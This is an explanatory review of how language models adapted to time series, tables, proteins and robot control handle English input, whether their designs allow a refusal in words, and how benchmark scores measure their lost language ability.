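# How language models adapted to non-linguistic data behave when given natural language

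## How are language models adapted to other kinds of data, and which of them can still read text?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, such as short words, parts of longer words, digits and commas. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands of tokens. The model looks up each number's embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand values that the later layers process. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, those layers combine self-attention, which mixes information from different positions in the sequence, with feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. A final output layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts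 the scores into probabilities.

The basic training task is to predict the next token. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of such predictions:

p(u₀, …, uₙ) = p(u₀) · p(u₁ | u₀) · … · p(uₙ | u₀, …, uₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights so that real text receives a high probability. To generate text, software draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the input and repeats. Neither process requires the tokens to be English, which makes it possible to adapt the model to other data.

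Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what users ask. Safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests. Both later stages often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the training.

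An adapted model is a language model that someone has retrained or rebuilt to work on data other than ordinary text, and its source model is the model they started from. If the source was a base model, it had no safety training to lose, so the adapted model's failure to refuse is not evidence that the adaptation damaged it. Several of the best-known adapted models start from base models.

### Retraining and what it can damage

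Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, narrower set of data. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for attention layers. The original layer computes XW from its input X, and the modified layer computes XW + XBA, where B and A are the added matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million values, while B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536. Deleting BA restores the original layer exactly, but while BA is in place it can alter every output, including text, so freezing the original weights does not guarantee unchanged behaviour.

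Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability caused by training on something new. A common precaution is replay, which means mixing ordinary text or instruction data into the new training data.

Researchers use several measures of the language behavior a model retains after adaptation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects; with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a given format. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model might keep its MMLU score but stop obeying format instructions, and a model that produces gibberish has a refusal rate near zero even though its answers are useless. All three measures require text output, so the refusal rate of a model that outputs only forecasts is undefined rather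 than zero.

### Why use a language model for other data?

One motive for adapting language models is a shortage of other kinds of data. In *One Fits All*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2023) point out that the largest time-series datasets came to less than 10 gigabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model. They proposed reusing a trained language model's layers. They argue that this works because self-attention trained on text performs a generic operation close to principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. Gruver and colleagues found a related pattern in base models, where those with higher MMLU scores also made better forecasts.

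It is less clear how much the language pretraining contributes. When Zhou and colleagues compared models on long-range forecasting, the adapted model did better than most of the others, but PatchTST, a transformer with no language pretraining, had a lower average squared error (0.446 against 0.516).

Other researchers use language models because they need the model to read text. In *ProLLaMA*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe that a string of amino acids cannot express the request to predict a protein's property, so a protein model that does several jobs on demand needs a second language for its instructions. In *TsLLM*, Parker, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for signals, because a clinician interprets an electrocardiogram alongside symptoms and lab results, and much of that context is text.

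These motives lead to very different models, because researchers can discard the vocabulary if they want only the model's layers, but not if they want its ability to use language.

### An English sentence in a protein model

Unlike adapted models, the protein model ESM-2 was never trained on English. It was trained from scratch on amino-acid sequences. According to the documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains a widely used library for running them, ESM-2 was trained by masked language modelling, in which some of the letters in a sequence are hidden and the model predicts them from the rest.

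The library's introductory page nevertheless included sample code that passes the sentence "Hello, my dog is cute" to ESM-2 and selects a predicted class. A user quoted the code in a forum thread, *How could protein language models generate outputs for natural language input texts?*, and asked why the code returned numbers without a warning.

Whether an adapted model can still read text depends first on its vocabulary. The copy of the ESM vocabulary that jaykmr posted with *ESMCrystal_t6_8M_v1*, a related protein model, has 33 entries. Twenty-five are capital letters (all but J), which represent the 20 standard amino acids and some rare or ambiguous ones. The rest are a full stop, a hyphen and six special entries, including markers for "start", "end" and "unknown". The vocabulary has no lower-case letters, comma or space.

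In a copy of the tokenizer code on Hugging Face, the tokenizer cuts every vocabulary entry out of the text whole and splits the remaining text at the spaces. It then looks up each piece in the vocabulary. If a piece is missing, the lookup returns the number for "unknown" by default, and the program continues without an error.

Applying these rules to the sentence by hand gives six pieces. The capital H is in the vocabulary, so it is kept as the code for the amino acid histidine. The other five pieces, "ello,", "my", "dog", "is" and "cute", each become "unknown". With the vocabulary list numbered from zero, the model should receive 0, 21, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, which stand for start, histidine, five unknowns and end. The forum reply marks every word as unknown, which is correct except for the H.

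Typing the sentence in capitals would be worse, because ESM-2 would then process it as a short protein. All sixteen letters of HELLO, MY DOG IS CUTE are valid amino-acid codes, so by the same rules only the comma would count as unknown.

The pipeline returns scores even when the input isn't a protein, because no step checks whether it is one. The "unknown" token has an embedding like any other vocabulary entry, so the model's layers process it as usual. The classifying layer then returns one score per class, and the last line of the sample code picks the highest. The scores would mean little even for a real protein, because Hugging Face's *ESM-2* page presents the model as one for filling in masked letters and as a starting point for fine-tuning, so a classifying layer would still need its own training.

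ESM-2 cannot complain as a chat model can, because no sequence of tokens in its vocabulary forms a complaint. One reply in the thread says the model "has not been trained to complain", which is true but understates the problem. A warning would have to come from the surrounding software, but the usual software silently substitutes an "unknown" token instead. Keras' *ESMTokenizer*, from a separate library, also does this by default. Hugging Face's *ESMC* (2026) page describes a newer family of protein models, added to its library in August 2026, that is likewise trained on amino-acid sequences alone.

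So a model can accept text without reading it. We can check whether the adapted models below read text by tracing how each one processes the same question. Suppose a user has a record, such as a week of electricity readings, a table row, or a protein, and types "What is unusual about this record?"

### Replacing the output layer: GPT4TS

GPT4TS, also called One Fits All, is a forecaster that Zhou and colleagues built from GPT-2, a base model OpenAI released in 2019. The standard version keeps six of GPT-2's layers. Training leaves the self-attention and feed-forward weights frozen but updates the normalisation layers and the positional embeddings, which encode each item's position in the sequence.

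The software rescales each input series by the series' own mean and variance, then cuts it into patches of adjacent time steps. A new linear layer maps each patch to a vector of the width that GPT-2's layers expect. After the transformer layers, another new linear layer maps the result to the forecast, and the software reverses the rescaling. *PowerPM* (2024), which reimplemented the system as a baseline for a model of power systems, reports that it has about 105 million parameters, of which training updates 24 million.

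A language model adapted to time series cannot read a typed question if its tokenizer and word embeddings have been removed, because its input layer accepts only patches of numbers. A user could convert the letters to character codes and submit those, but the network would process them as it does measurements such as kilowatts. It outputs a series of future values, or a score for each class if the task is classification, so it cannot answer or refuse in words.

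The six layers that the system keeps have the same self-attention and feed-forward weights that GPT-2 learned from text, so this is different from catastrophic forgetting. The system can't read or write text because it discards the rest of GPT-2, including the parts that carried words into and out of those layers.

### Translating the input for a frozen model: Time-LLM

*Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) goes further in preserving the source model by leaving Llama-7B, Meta's base model from early 2023, completely frozen and training only small components before and after it. In the *PowerPM* reimplementation, these components make up 58.6 million of 7.28 billion parameters, or less than 1%.

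The component in front of Llama maps patches of the series into the word-embedding space. It condenses Llama's vocabulary into a much smaller set of vectors, which the paper calls text prototypes, and uses attention to express each patch as a weighted mixture of them. The patch supplies the query Q, the prototypes supply the keys K and values V, and the mixture is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the width of the vectors. Jin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a patch that corresponds to "short up then down steadily", but training minimises only the forecast error, so a prototype need not match a description that a person would give.

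This system does accept English. The software places an ordinary text prompt before the translated patches. The prompt contains a description of the dataset, an instruction (predict so many steps from so many previous ones) and some statistics, such as the minimum, the median and the overall trend. A user could add the question about the unusual record to this prompt. Llama's tokenizer would split it into tokens and Llama's layers would process them, as in the unmodified model.

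The software then discards the output at the prompt's positions. It flattens the vectors at the series' positions into one list and projects that list to the forecast values. The question can therefore change the forecast through attention, but the model cannot answer it. A harmful request in the prompt would also produce a forecast. Separate tests examine whether forecasters use the text they are given.

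Jin and colleagues chose numeric output because, they argue, language models handle high-precision numerals poorly and different tokenizers split the same decimal differently. For example, the "61" in 0.61 may be one token or two.

Numeric heads are also common in models for sensor data. According to *OpenTSLM* (2025), SensorLLM first learns to write caption-like summaries of sensor data, then classifies the data through a projection layer, which restricts free-form output.

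### Writing the data out as text: LLMTime and Tabula-8B

The simplest approach leaves the architecture unchanged and writes the data as text. LLMTime, a method from Gruver and colleagues, does this for time series without further training. It rescales the values, fixes their precision, drops the decimal points and separates time steps with commas. For GPT-3 it also puts a space between digits, because its tokenizer would otherwise split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. At two digits of precision, the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 becomes "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". LLMTime then samples perhaps 20 continuations of the string from the model and uses the median at each time step as the forecast.

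LLMTime is a way of prompting a language model that has not been adapted. It is a useful limiting case because the model keeps all its language ability and only the surrounding software restricts it. The prompt can include the question about the unusual record as plain text beside the digits. Whether the output can contain words depends on the software. LLMTime adjusts token scores to control sampling. When it computes the likelihood of a series and has access to the model's scores, it sets the probability of every token outside the number format to zero. A similar filter on generation would block a refusal, even one to which the model gave a high probability, until the filter was removed.

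Gruver and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could talk about a numerical series as well as continue it. They gave it the code for several synthetic functions, showed it one series and asked which function had produced it. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 did much better than chance, but it identified patterns less well than when it simply continued the numbers. Its ability to work with the data was only partly connected to its ability to talk about the data, even though nobody had retrained it.

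They also found that the chat versions of Llama 2 tended to forecast markedly worse than the base versions of the same size. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 as well, although its tokenizer and the limits of its programming interface make that comparison hard to interpret. Anyone who cares only about forecasting error therefore has a reason to start with a base model, which has had no safety training.

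Tabula-8B applies the same idea to tables and adds a great deal of training. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) fine-tuned every weight of Llama 3-8B on table rows written out as sentences. In an example from their weather table, the prompt begins "Predict the value of weather" and lists the options sun, rain and snow. It then gives the value in each of the other columns ("The date is 2015-03-22. The precipitation is 1.0."), asks for the value of weather, repeats the options and ends with an end-of-input marker. The correct output is "rain" followed by an end-of-answer marker.

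Training covered roughly 8 billion tokens, but the error signal came only from the answer and its end mark. The model therefore received many column names and values as input but was trained to produce only short labels.

Tabula-8B can take our question as input because its tokenizer still covers English. It can in principle output any English text, including a refusal, because its output layer still scores Llama 3's whole vocabulary, plus three new tokens. A refusal would be surprising, though, partly because the model's training was narrow and partly because it never learned to follow general instructions. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, confirm that it was built from the base Llama 3-8B and received no general instruction tuning.

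Gorla and Puduppully's re-evaluation also casts doubt on what the table training achieved. Gardner and colleagues had reported that Tabula-8B's accuracy was 17 percentage points above random guessing on unseen tables with no examples. Gorla and Puduppully instead compared the model with a rule that always picks the most frequent class, on 165 datasets. The median gain was 2.5 points on two-way classification and −0.3 points on classification with more categories. The only large gain, 32.6 points, was in predicting which quarter of the range a number falls in, and part of that came from leaked test data. They then fine-tuned the same base model on 50,000 general instructions that contained no tables. On standard classification, it recovered 92.2% of the performance of Tabula-8B, which had trained on millions of tables.

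Language models can also take molecules as text, because chemists already write them as strings of letters. Google's TxGemma, a family of models for drug development, takes them in that form.

### Adding tokens or continuing the training: ChatTime and ProLLaMA

Writing numbers as digits takes many tokens. *ChatTime* (Wang, Qi and colleagues) counts 34 tokens for four values in the GPT version of the LLMTime format and 22 in the Llama version. The ChatTime model needs seven because it adds values to its vocabulary as if they were words of a foreign language.

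The procedure first scales the known part of the series to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. If the readings so far lie between 50 and 150, a reading of 120 becomes (120 − 50)/100 − 0.5 = 0.2. The software then divides the interval from −1 to 1 into 10,000 bins and gives each bin a token, with one more token for missing values. The bins beyond ±0.5 allow the model to forecast values outside the known range, but only from 0 to 200 in this example.

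Wang and colleagues then continued pretraining the base Llama-2-7B on a million time-series slices. They used LoRA at rank 8 and also trained the embedding and output layers, since the new tokens had no useful vectors yet. A second phase used 100,000 instruction examples, split equally among forecasting, forecasting with text such as weather reports as context, questions about time series, and ordinary text questions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The Alpaca questions served as replay, which they said was meant to retain the model's ability to reason in text.

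ChatTime can take in and produce both text and time series. The question about the unusual record is similar to its training questions, at least if the unusual feature is one of the four simple kinds that the synthetic questions cover. The model can refuse in words, but any tendency to do so would have to come from the 25,000 general examples or the pretraining text, because ChatTime was built from a base model.

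ProLLaMA was adapted to proteins in a similar way. Lv and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 on almost 53 million protein sequences, again with LoRA but at the much higher rank of 128. To save computation, they first pruned the vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 1,045, using rules such as keeping only tokens made up of the 20 amino-acid letters. With this vocabulary, the model is nearly as unable to read English as ESM-2, because it has no tokens for lower-case words. The pruned entries can be restored to their original positions after training, and the next stage, which needs English, used a vocabulary of 25,466 entries.

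That stage used about 12.7 million instruction examples for two tasks: naming the superfamily (a broad group of related proteins) of a given sequence, and writing a sequence that belongs to a given superfamily. The model can therefore read and produce both words and protein sequences. Lv and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the tasks it can perform depend on those in the instruction data, which do not include answering "What is unusual about this record?"

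They also state that LoRA prevents catastrophic forgetting and that the unchanged parameters preserve Llama 2's language abilities. The design alone is weak support for this, because the added matrices act on English text as much as on proteins, and the first stage also changed the embedding and output layers, which LoRA does not protect. Measuring how much of Llama 2's language ability remains requires testing the adapted model on text.

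### Attaching an encoder: TsLLM and OpenTSLM

A dense signal needs many tokens even at one token per value. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads, each read 100 times a second, contains 12,000 values, and Parker and colleagues report that a standard tokenizer needs 84,000 tokens for it. An encoder avoids this. It is a separate network that turns the signal into vectors, which the language model can take as input alongside word embeddings.

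In TsLLM, each vector stands for a patch of 32 readings, so the same electrocardiogram takes up fewer than 400 positions. A placeholder token marks each position in the text, and the software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the encoded patch. The software also adds a second vector for the original scale, since the shape of a signal alone does not show, for example, that a heart rate is 200. When the model outputs a placeholder, a decoder turns the vector at that position into 32 new readings. Both input and output can therefore alternate between text and signal.

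The new components have 6.7 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the source model, Qwen2.5-7B. Parker and colleagues first trained only the connecting layers, then unfroze the whole model and trained it on 9 billion tokens of mixed data, and finished with 20 billion tokens of requests and responses.

These models give an English answer about the signal, which is presumably what the user wanted, and they can also refuse. The exception is classification tasks, where Parker and colleagues restrict the output to valid class names, so no refusal can appear, just as none could pass a filter that admits only digits.

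*OpenTSLM* compares two ways of attaching an encoder for medical signals to small Llama and Gemma models of up to 3 billion parameters. One version places the encoded signal among the word embeddings and fine-tunes the language model with LoRA. The other freezes the language model and inserts new attention layers between its existing ones to bring in information from the signal. Each inserted layer computes x + γ · (attention to the signal), where x is what the language model would otherwise have passed on and γ is a learned gate. If γ is zero, the language model computes exactly what it did before the layers were added. The gated design therefore gives a stronger reason than LoRA does to expect the original language behaviour when the prompt contains no signal.

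Both versions can still write sentences. They output only text, never a series, and give a short rationale followed by a line with the final answer. On sleep staging, which means naming the stage of sleep from 30 seconds of brain activity, the best result with an encoder trained from scratch was 69.88%, compared with 9.05% for language models fine-tuned on the same data written out as digits.

### The five designs compared

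In the last column of the table, "possible" means only that the output layer can produce the words of a refusal. Whether a model would produce them depends on its source model's training and on how adaptation changed that model.

| Design | Examples and source models | Can an English question enter? | What can come out | Refusal in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input and output layers | GPT4TS (GPT-2) | No | Forecast values or class scores | Impossible |
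| Frozen model with translated input and numeric output | Time-LLM (Llama-7B) | Yes, in the prompt before the series | Forecast values | Impossible |
| Data written as text | LLMTime (GPT-3, Llama 2, no retraining); Tabula-8B (Llama 3-8B) | Yes | Any text; LLMTime keeps only numbers, and Tabula-8B trained on short labels | Possible, unless software filters the output |
| New tokens or continued training | ChatTime, ProLLaMA (both Llama 2) | Yes | Text, plus series values (ChatTime) or proteins (ProLLaMA) | Possible |
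| Attached encoder | TsLLM (Qwen2.5-7B); OpenTSLM (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3) | Yes, next to the encoded signal | Text; TsLLM can also output series | Possible, unless software restricts the answer to a list |

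## How much general language ability do they lose?

A model that can still read and write text after adaptation may do so less well than before. Developers can measure this directly by giving the source model and the adapted model the same text-only test and comparing the scores, but they often don't. In *Chat-TS*, Quinlan, Li and Zhu (2025) observed that developers of time-series models built on language models either had not preserved the source model's language ability or had not measured it, and argued that such a test should be standard.

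### Early measurements with arithmetic

Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, report early before-and-after scores for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words and cannot hold a conversation. They trained DistilBERT on 21,838 additions and subtractions, fine-tuned the result on five language tasks, and compared it with a DistilBERT that had never seen the arithmetic. The score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 0.48 to 0, on a correlation scale where 0 means no relation to the right answers. Accuracy in judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

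The same three researchers repeated the experiment with the full BERT and 41,250 arithmetic problems. In *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency* (2023), they report results on GLUE, a standard collection of nine language-understanding tasks. BERT got worse on eight of the nine, and very unevenly:

- Grammaticality fell from 0.59 to 0.08.
- Accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither fell from 83.9% to 32.7%, about what guessing among three answers would earn.
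- Accuracy at deciding whether a passage answers a question fell from 90.6% to 50.5%, which is also chance.
- Sentiment fell by less than four points.
- The only task that did not get worse was working out what a pronoun refers to. BERT had scored 56.3% on this two-way choice before the arithmetic, so it had little to lose.

The 2022 experiment fine-tuned each model on the language task before testing it. A score near chance therefore means that training on arithmetic had made the model hard to retrain, which is somewhat different from forgetting. Either way, a researcher who tested only sentiment would have concluded that the arithmetic training did almost no harm, so Sharma and colleagues asked developers to disclose results on a range of language tasks.

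### Time series: a large loss and two small ones

*TimeBraid* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement on a recent time-series model. TimeBraid joins a language model (Qwen3-1.7B in the tested version) to a forecaster pretrained on numerical series. New attention layers let text and series positions exchange information. The output of each new layer passes through a matrix that starts at zero, so before training the combined system processes text exactly as Qwen3 does. Training then updates every weight, including all of the language model's.

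The first training stage, called alignment, uses 2.23 million examples that pair a series with text. Some ask for a description of the series, and 70% ask for a forecast, often under a condition stated in words. The second stage is 30,000 steps of instruction tuning on a broad mixture of forecasting, question answering and captioning. Wang and colleagues gave the language model MMLU at each point, with five solved examples before every question:

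| Point in training | MMLU, no replay during alignment | MMLU, replay during alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before adaptation | 60.30% | 60.30% |
| After alignment | 40.88% | 53.38% |
| After instruction tuning | 50.68% | 50.09% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the source model started 35.3 points above chance. Alignment removed more than half of that margin, but the released model was back to just under three-quarters of it. The paper's introduction says the design works by "substantially preserving" the language model's abilities, but the appendix reports that the released model scores 9.6 points below its source.

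The model trained with replay during alignment scored 12.5 points higher at the end of that stage than the model trained without it. During instruction tuning, the first model's score fell and the second's rose, so the two finished almost equal, near 50%. This suggests that the final score depends mostly on what the last stage contains.

Wang and colleagues credit the recovery to the 11.69% of the second stage that they label "unimodal", meaning text alone or series alone. But most of that share is number series, and ordinary text instructions make up only 4.12% of the stage. Much of the rest of the stage also requires the model to read English questions and write English answers. Because the two runs differ only in the first stage, comparing them cannot establish which part of the second stage restored the score.

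Chat-TS shows a much smaller loss. Quinlan and colleagues added about 8,000 tokens for numerical values to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1-8B. They first trained only the embedding and output layers on 115,000 time series, then trained the whole model on about 18,000 synthetic conversations about time series and 100,000 ordinary text instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, accuracy fell from 37.6% to 35.6%. Scores on two other reasoning tests, Big-Bench Hard and GPQA, rose by less than their margins of error.

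The paper describes the language ability as intact because every score is within two points of the original. The changes are small, although the MMLU-Pro drop is five times the stated error of 0.4 points. Part of that drop is unrelated to time series, since a version of Llama that Quinlan and colleagues trained only on the text instructions also fell, to 36.7%.

The 100,000 text instructions do not seem to be what protected the model, since two versions trained without them scored 36.0% and 36.3% in the paper's comparisons, slightly better than the full Chat-TS. A likelier explanation is that the training was too short to do much damage. Chat-TS's main stage was a single pass through about 118,000 examples, while TimeBraid's two stages used about 6 million (47,000 steps of 128 examples each) at the same learning rate. The two projects also differ in the size of the source model, the share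 of ordinary text and the test used, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the amount of training.

TsLLM complicates that explanation, because its training was long (30 billion tokens) and it too shows almost no loss. Parker and colleagues report these scores for TsLLM and for a comparison model:

| Test | TsLLM | Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on TsLLM's text-only data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 53.5 | 53.5 |
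| LiveBench | 32.4 | 32.9 |
| GPQA | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| MATH | 68.9 | 68.1 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.2 |

The second column shows results for a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that Parker and colleagues fine-tuned on the same text-only datasets as TsLLM, not for the original model. Comparing TsLLM with this copy isolates the effect of adding time series, which was close to zero, but doesn't show how far both models had moved from the original. If the text training had lowered scores by five points, both columns would include that loss and the difference between them would still be close to zero.

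### Proteins: an assertion and two measurements

Lv and colleagues infer from ProLLaMA's design that it keeps Llama 2's language abilities. Such inferences are risky. For example, TimeBraid's zero-initialised layers guaranteed unchanged behaviour only at the start of training.

*RumiFold* (November 2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to fold proteins and reason about their function. After 95,000 training updates, its scores had fallen by 14.2 percentage points on MMLU, 17.0 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 19.4 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and 21.1 on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems).

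Further fine-tuning could deepen the loss or reduce it. Fine-tuning RumiFold on Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, increased its MMLU deficit to 18.6 points. Fine-tuning on Prot2Text, whose answers are written descriptions of proteins, reduced the deficit to 10.4 points. Training to write English may explain the difference, but TruthfulQA scores got worse in both cases.

The paper also includes a control that helps with the question TsLLM left open. The developers trained Qwen3-8B on the replay data alone, with no proteins, for about 44,000 steps, and it still lost 7.4 points on MMLU and 8.7 on GSM8K. So continued training on general text can do noticeable harm by itself, presumably because the new text is worse or narrower than the source model's training data. Subtracting 7.4 from 14.2 does not give the loss due to proteins, because the control ran for fewer steps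 and the developers tested it with solved examples in the prompt but tested RumiFold without them.

*Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) reports a better outcome, with general capability retained after training. The paper compares seven ways of turning a protein's three-dimensional shape into tokens. For each one, the researchers extended the same source model's vocabulary and continued its pretraining for 2 billion tokens. The source model answered 77.43% of a 350-question sample of MMLU-Pro correctly, and adding the new vocabulary without any training changed none of its answers. After training, the seven models' accuracies spanned 3.7 points.

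With only 350 questions, sampling error alone is roughly 4 points either way, so the test would have caught a collapse as large as RumiFold's but could easily have missed a two-point loss like that of Chat-TS. However, all seven models wrote about half as much reasoning before answering as the source model had, which a user would notice but an accuracy score does not measure.

The developers also warn against relying on the training loss on general text instead of running a test. That loss was nearly identical across the seven models (2.166 to 2.170), so by that measure they would all have seemed equally safe. The warning is sensible, but the 3.7-point spread in accuracy is weak support for it, since noise could have produced most of that spread.

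For small molecules, Google ran MMLU on TxGemma as well.

### Robots: conversation can disappear entirely

Researchers have tested robot models more thoroughly than any of the models above, and all the evidence in this part comes from robot models. They start as vision-language models, which accept images and text. Further training on recordings of robots at work turns them into vision-language-action models, which output movements. Most of the tests ask questions about pictures, so a lower score can reflect damage to vision, to language or to the link between them.

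Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatVLA*, trained one robot design, built on the small vision-language model Qwen2-VL, with three different mixtures of data. They then ran six question-answering and general-understanding benchmarks:

- Robot recordings alone brought the score to 0 on all six. Asked a question, the model produced only what the paper calls "murmuring".
- Robot recordings with short written reasoning attached, all following a fixed template, lifted the scores clearly above zero.
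- Three parts robot data to one part image-and-text pairs gave the smallest loss, but success at real robot tasks dropped sharply.

The result for the second mixture is the most surprising, because stock phrases about moving objects contain little general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model kept some of this knowledge, but that robot training had partly disconnected it from the text the model generates.

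Zhou and colleagues also tested published models. OpenVLA, a widely used robot model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0 on all 13 benchmarks. Their own ChatVLA has separate feed-forward layers for control and for understanding, and is trained again on image-and-text data after the robot training. It came fairly close to the model it was adapted from, scoring 37.4 against 41.1 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and 71.2 against 79.7 on reading text in photographs. More image-and-text data did not help much. When they raised its share of the training mixture from a quarter to three-quarters, the MMMU score fell slightly, to 35.3.

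Other robotics papers describe the same problem in more general terms. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) states as background that fine-tuning on robot data causes models to "largely lose" their original abilities. *ChatVLA-2* (2025) lists as a limitation that its training could not fully retain the source model's knowledge. *PriorVLA* (2026) shows examples in which full fine-tuning led to unreadable answers, but presents them as a diagnostic and not as a benchmark.

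A model that cannot answer in words may still retain knowledge. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act2Answer, a test in which such a model answers questions by using a simulated robot arm to place a cube on one of two pictures. The researchers adapted 1,720 questions from existing vision-language benchmarks and ran each one twice, swapping the pictures the second time, so that a model that always chose the left side would score only 50%.

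OpenVLA chose the right colour 89% of the time and the right shape 64%. In the other ten categories, which include emotions, traffic signs, clock times and celebrities, it scored near chance, between 45% and 52%. Most of the other robot models did little better. The exception was Magma, which was trained on vision-language and robot data together. It scored 94% on celebrities and 80% on traffic signs, though it too was at chance on counting. Mixed training does not guarantee scores like Magma's, since two other models trained this way did worse and InternVLA-M1 stayed near chance in most categories.

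Kachaev and colleagues put the gap between robot models and their source models at roughly 20 to 40 points in most categories, but the two groups took different tests. The robot models had to move a cube, whereas the source models looked at the first image of the scene and answered in text whether they could see a named picture and where it was.

PaliGemma, the source model of the robot model π0, scored 47% on colours in the text version, while π0 scored 86% by moving the cube. Robot training is unlikely to have taught π0 its colours. More probably, PaliGemma handled the format of the text question badly, since it scored near 50% in every category. Act2Answer is therefore good evidence that most current robot models cannot act on much general knowledge, but much weaker evidence of how much of that knowledge robot training removed.

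### The results side by side

| Adapted model | Source model | Training | Test | Before → after | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT with arithmetic | DistilBERT | 21,838 sums | Grammaticality; sentiment | 0.48 → 0.00; 89.7% → 87.6% | Sharma and colleagues, 2022 |
| BERT with arithmetic | BERT | 41,250 problems | Grammaticality; sentiment | 0.59 → 0.08; 91.6% → 88.1% | Sharma and colleagues, 2023 |
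| TimeBraid-2.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | All weights; about 6 million examples | MMLU, five solved examples | 60.3% → 50.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Chat-TS | Llama 3.1-8B | New tokens, then all weights; 118,000 examples | MMLU-Pro | 37.6% → 35.6% | Quinlan and colleagues |
| TsLLM | Qwen2.5-7B | Encoder, then all weights; 30 billion tokens | MMLU-Pro | 53.5 → 53.5 ("before" is a text-tuned copy) | Parker and colleagues |
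| RumiFold | Qwen3-8B | Protein data, 95,000 updates | MMLU; GSM8K | −14.2 points; −21.1 points | *RumiFold* |
| Seven protein-structure models | One shared source model | New tokens; 2 billion tokens | MMLU-Pro, 350 questions | 77.4% → "retained", spread of 3.7 points | *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers* |
| Robot model, robot data only | Qwen2-VL | Robot recordings | Six image-question benchmarks | Source model's scores → 0 on all six | Zhou and colleagues |
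| ChatVLA | Qwen2-VL | Robot data, then image-and-text data as well | MMMU | 41.1 → 37.4 | Zhou and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | Robot recordings | Celebrities: text question before, cube placement after | 99% → 50% (different tests) | Kachaev and colleagues |

The "before → after" column can't be used to rank the models, partly because chance scores differ between tests. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, about 10% on MMLU-Pro, at most 50% on Act2Answer and almost nothing on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. A 20-point fall on MMLU would reduce a model that started at 45% to chance, but one that started at 90% would still be well above it.

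Dividing the points lost by the source model's margin over guessing corrects for chance. By that measure, TimeBraid lost about 27% of the margin and Chat-TS about 7%. This doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between tests. A model may lose half its ability to answer easy questions and show no change on a test so hard that it was already mostly guessing. The baselines also differ, since TimeBraid is compared with its unmodified source model, TsLLM with a retrained one, and OpenVLA with one that was tested differently. Comparisons within a single paper, such as TimeBraid with and without replay, are the safest.

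### How a model can pass the test and fail to converse

There are two common ways to score a multiple-choice question, and they can give opposite pictures of the same damaged model.

In the first, the software never lets the model write anything. It feeds in the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", reads off the probabilities of the next token, and takes whichever of the four letters has the highest:

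chosen answer = the c in {A, B, C, D} with the largest p(c | question)

When a multiple-choice test is scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, all other tokens are ignored. Suppose that adaptation has left a time-series model with a strong tendency to produce numbers. After "Answer:" it gives 97% probability to tokens for numerical values, 1.5% to B, and 0.5% each to A, C and D. If B is correct, the model gets full marks for the question, even though a user who typed it would almost always get a number back. The model could score 100% on the whole test this way.

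In the second method, the model writes an answer and the software searches it for a letter. The same model would score close to zero this way. This probably explains OpenVLA's score of 0 on MMStar, one of the 13 benchmarks in the ChatVLA comparison. Random guessing on MMStar, which is multiple choice, would score about 25%. A score of 0 means that the model gave no usable answers, so it doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

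A probability-based score can miss that a model has lost the ability to converse, while a score based on written answers can make a change in output habits look like a loss of knowledge. Reporting both scores would distinguish these losses from each other. TsLLM's results on GSM8K and MATH are reassuring because those problems require written solutions.

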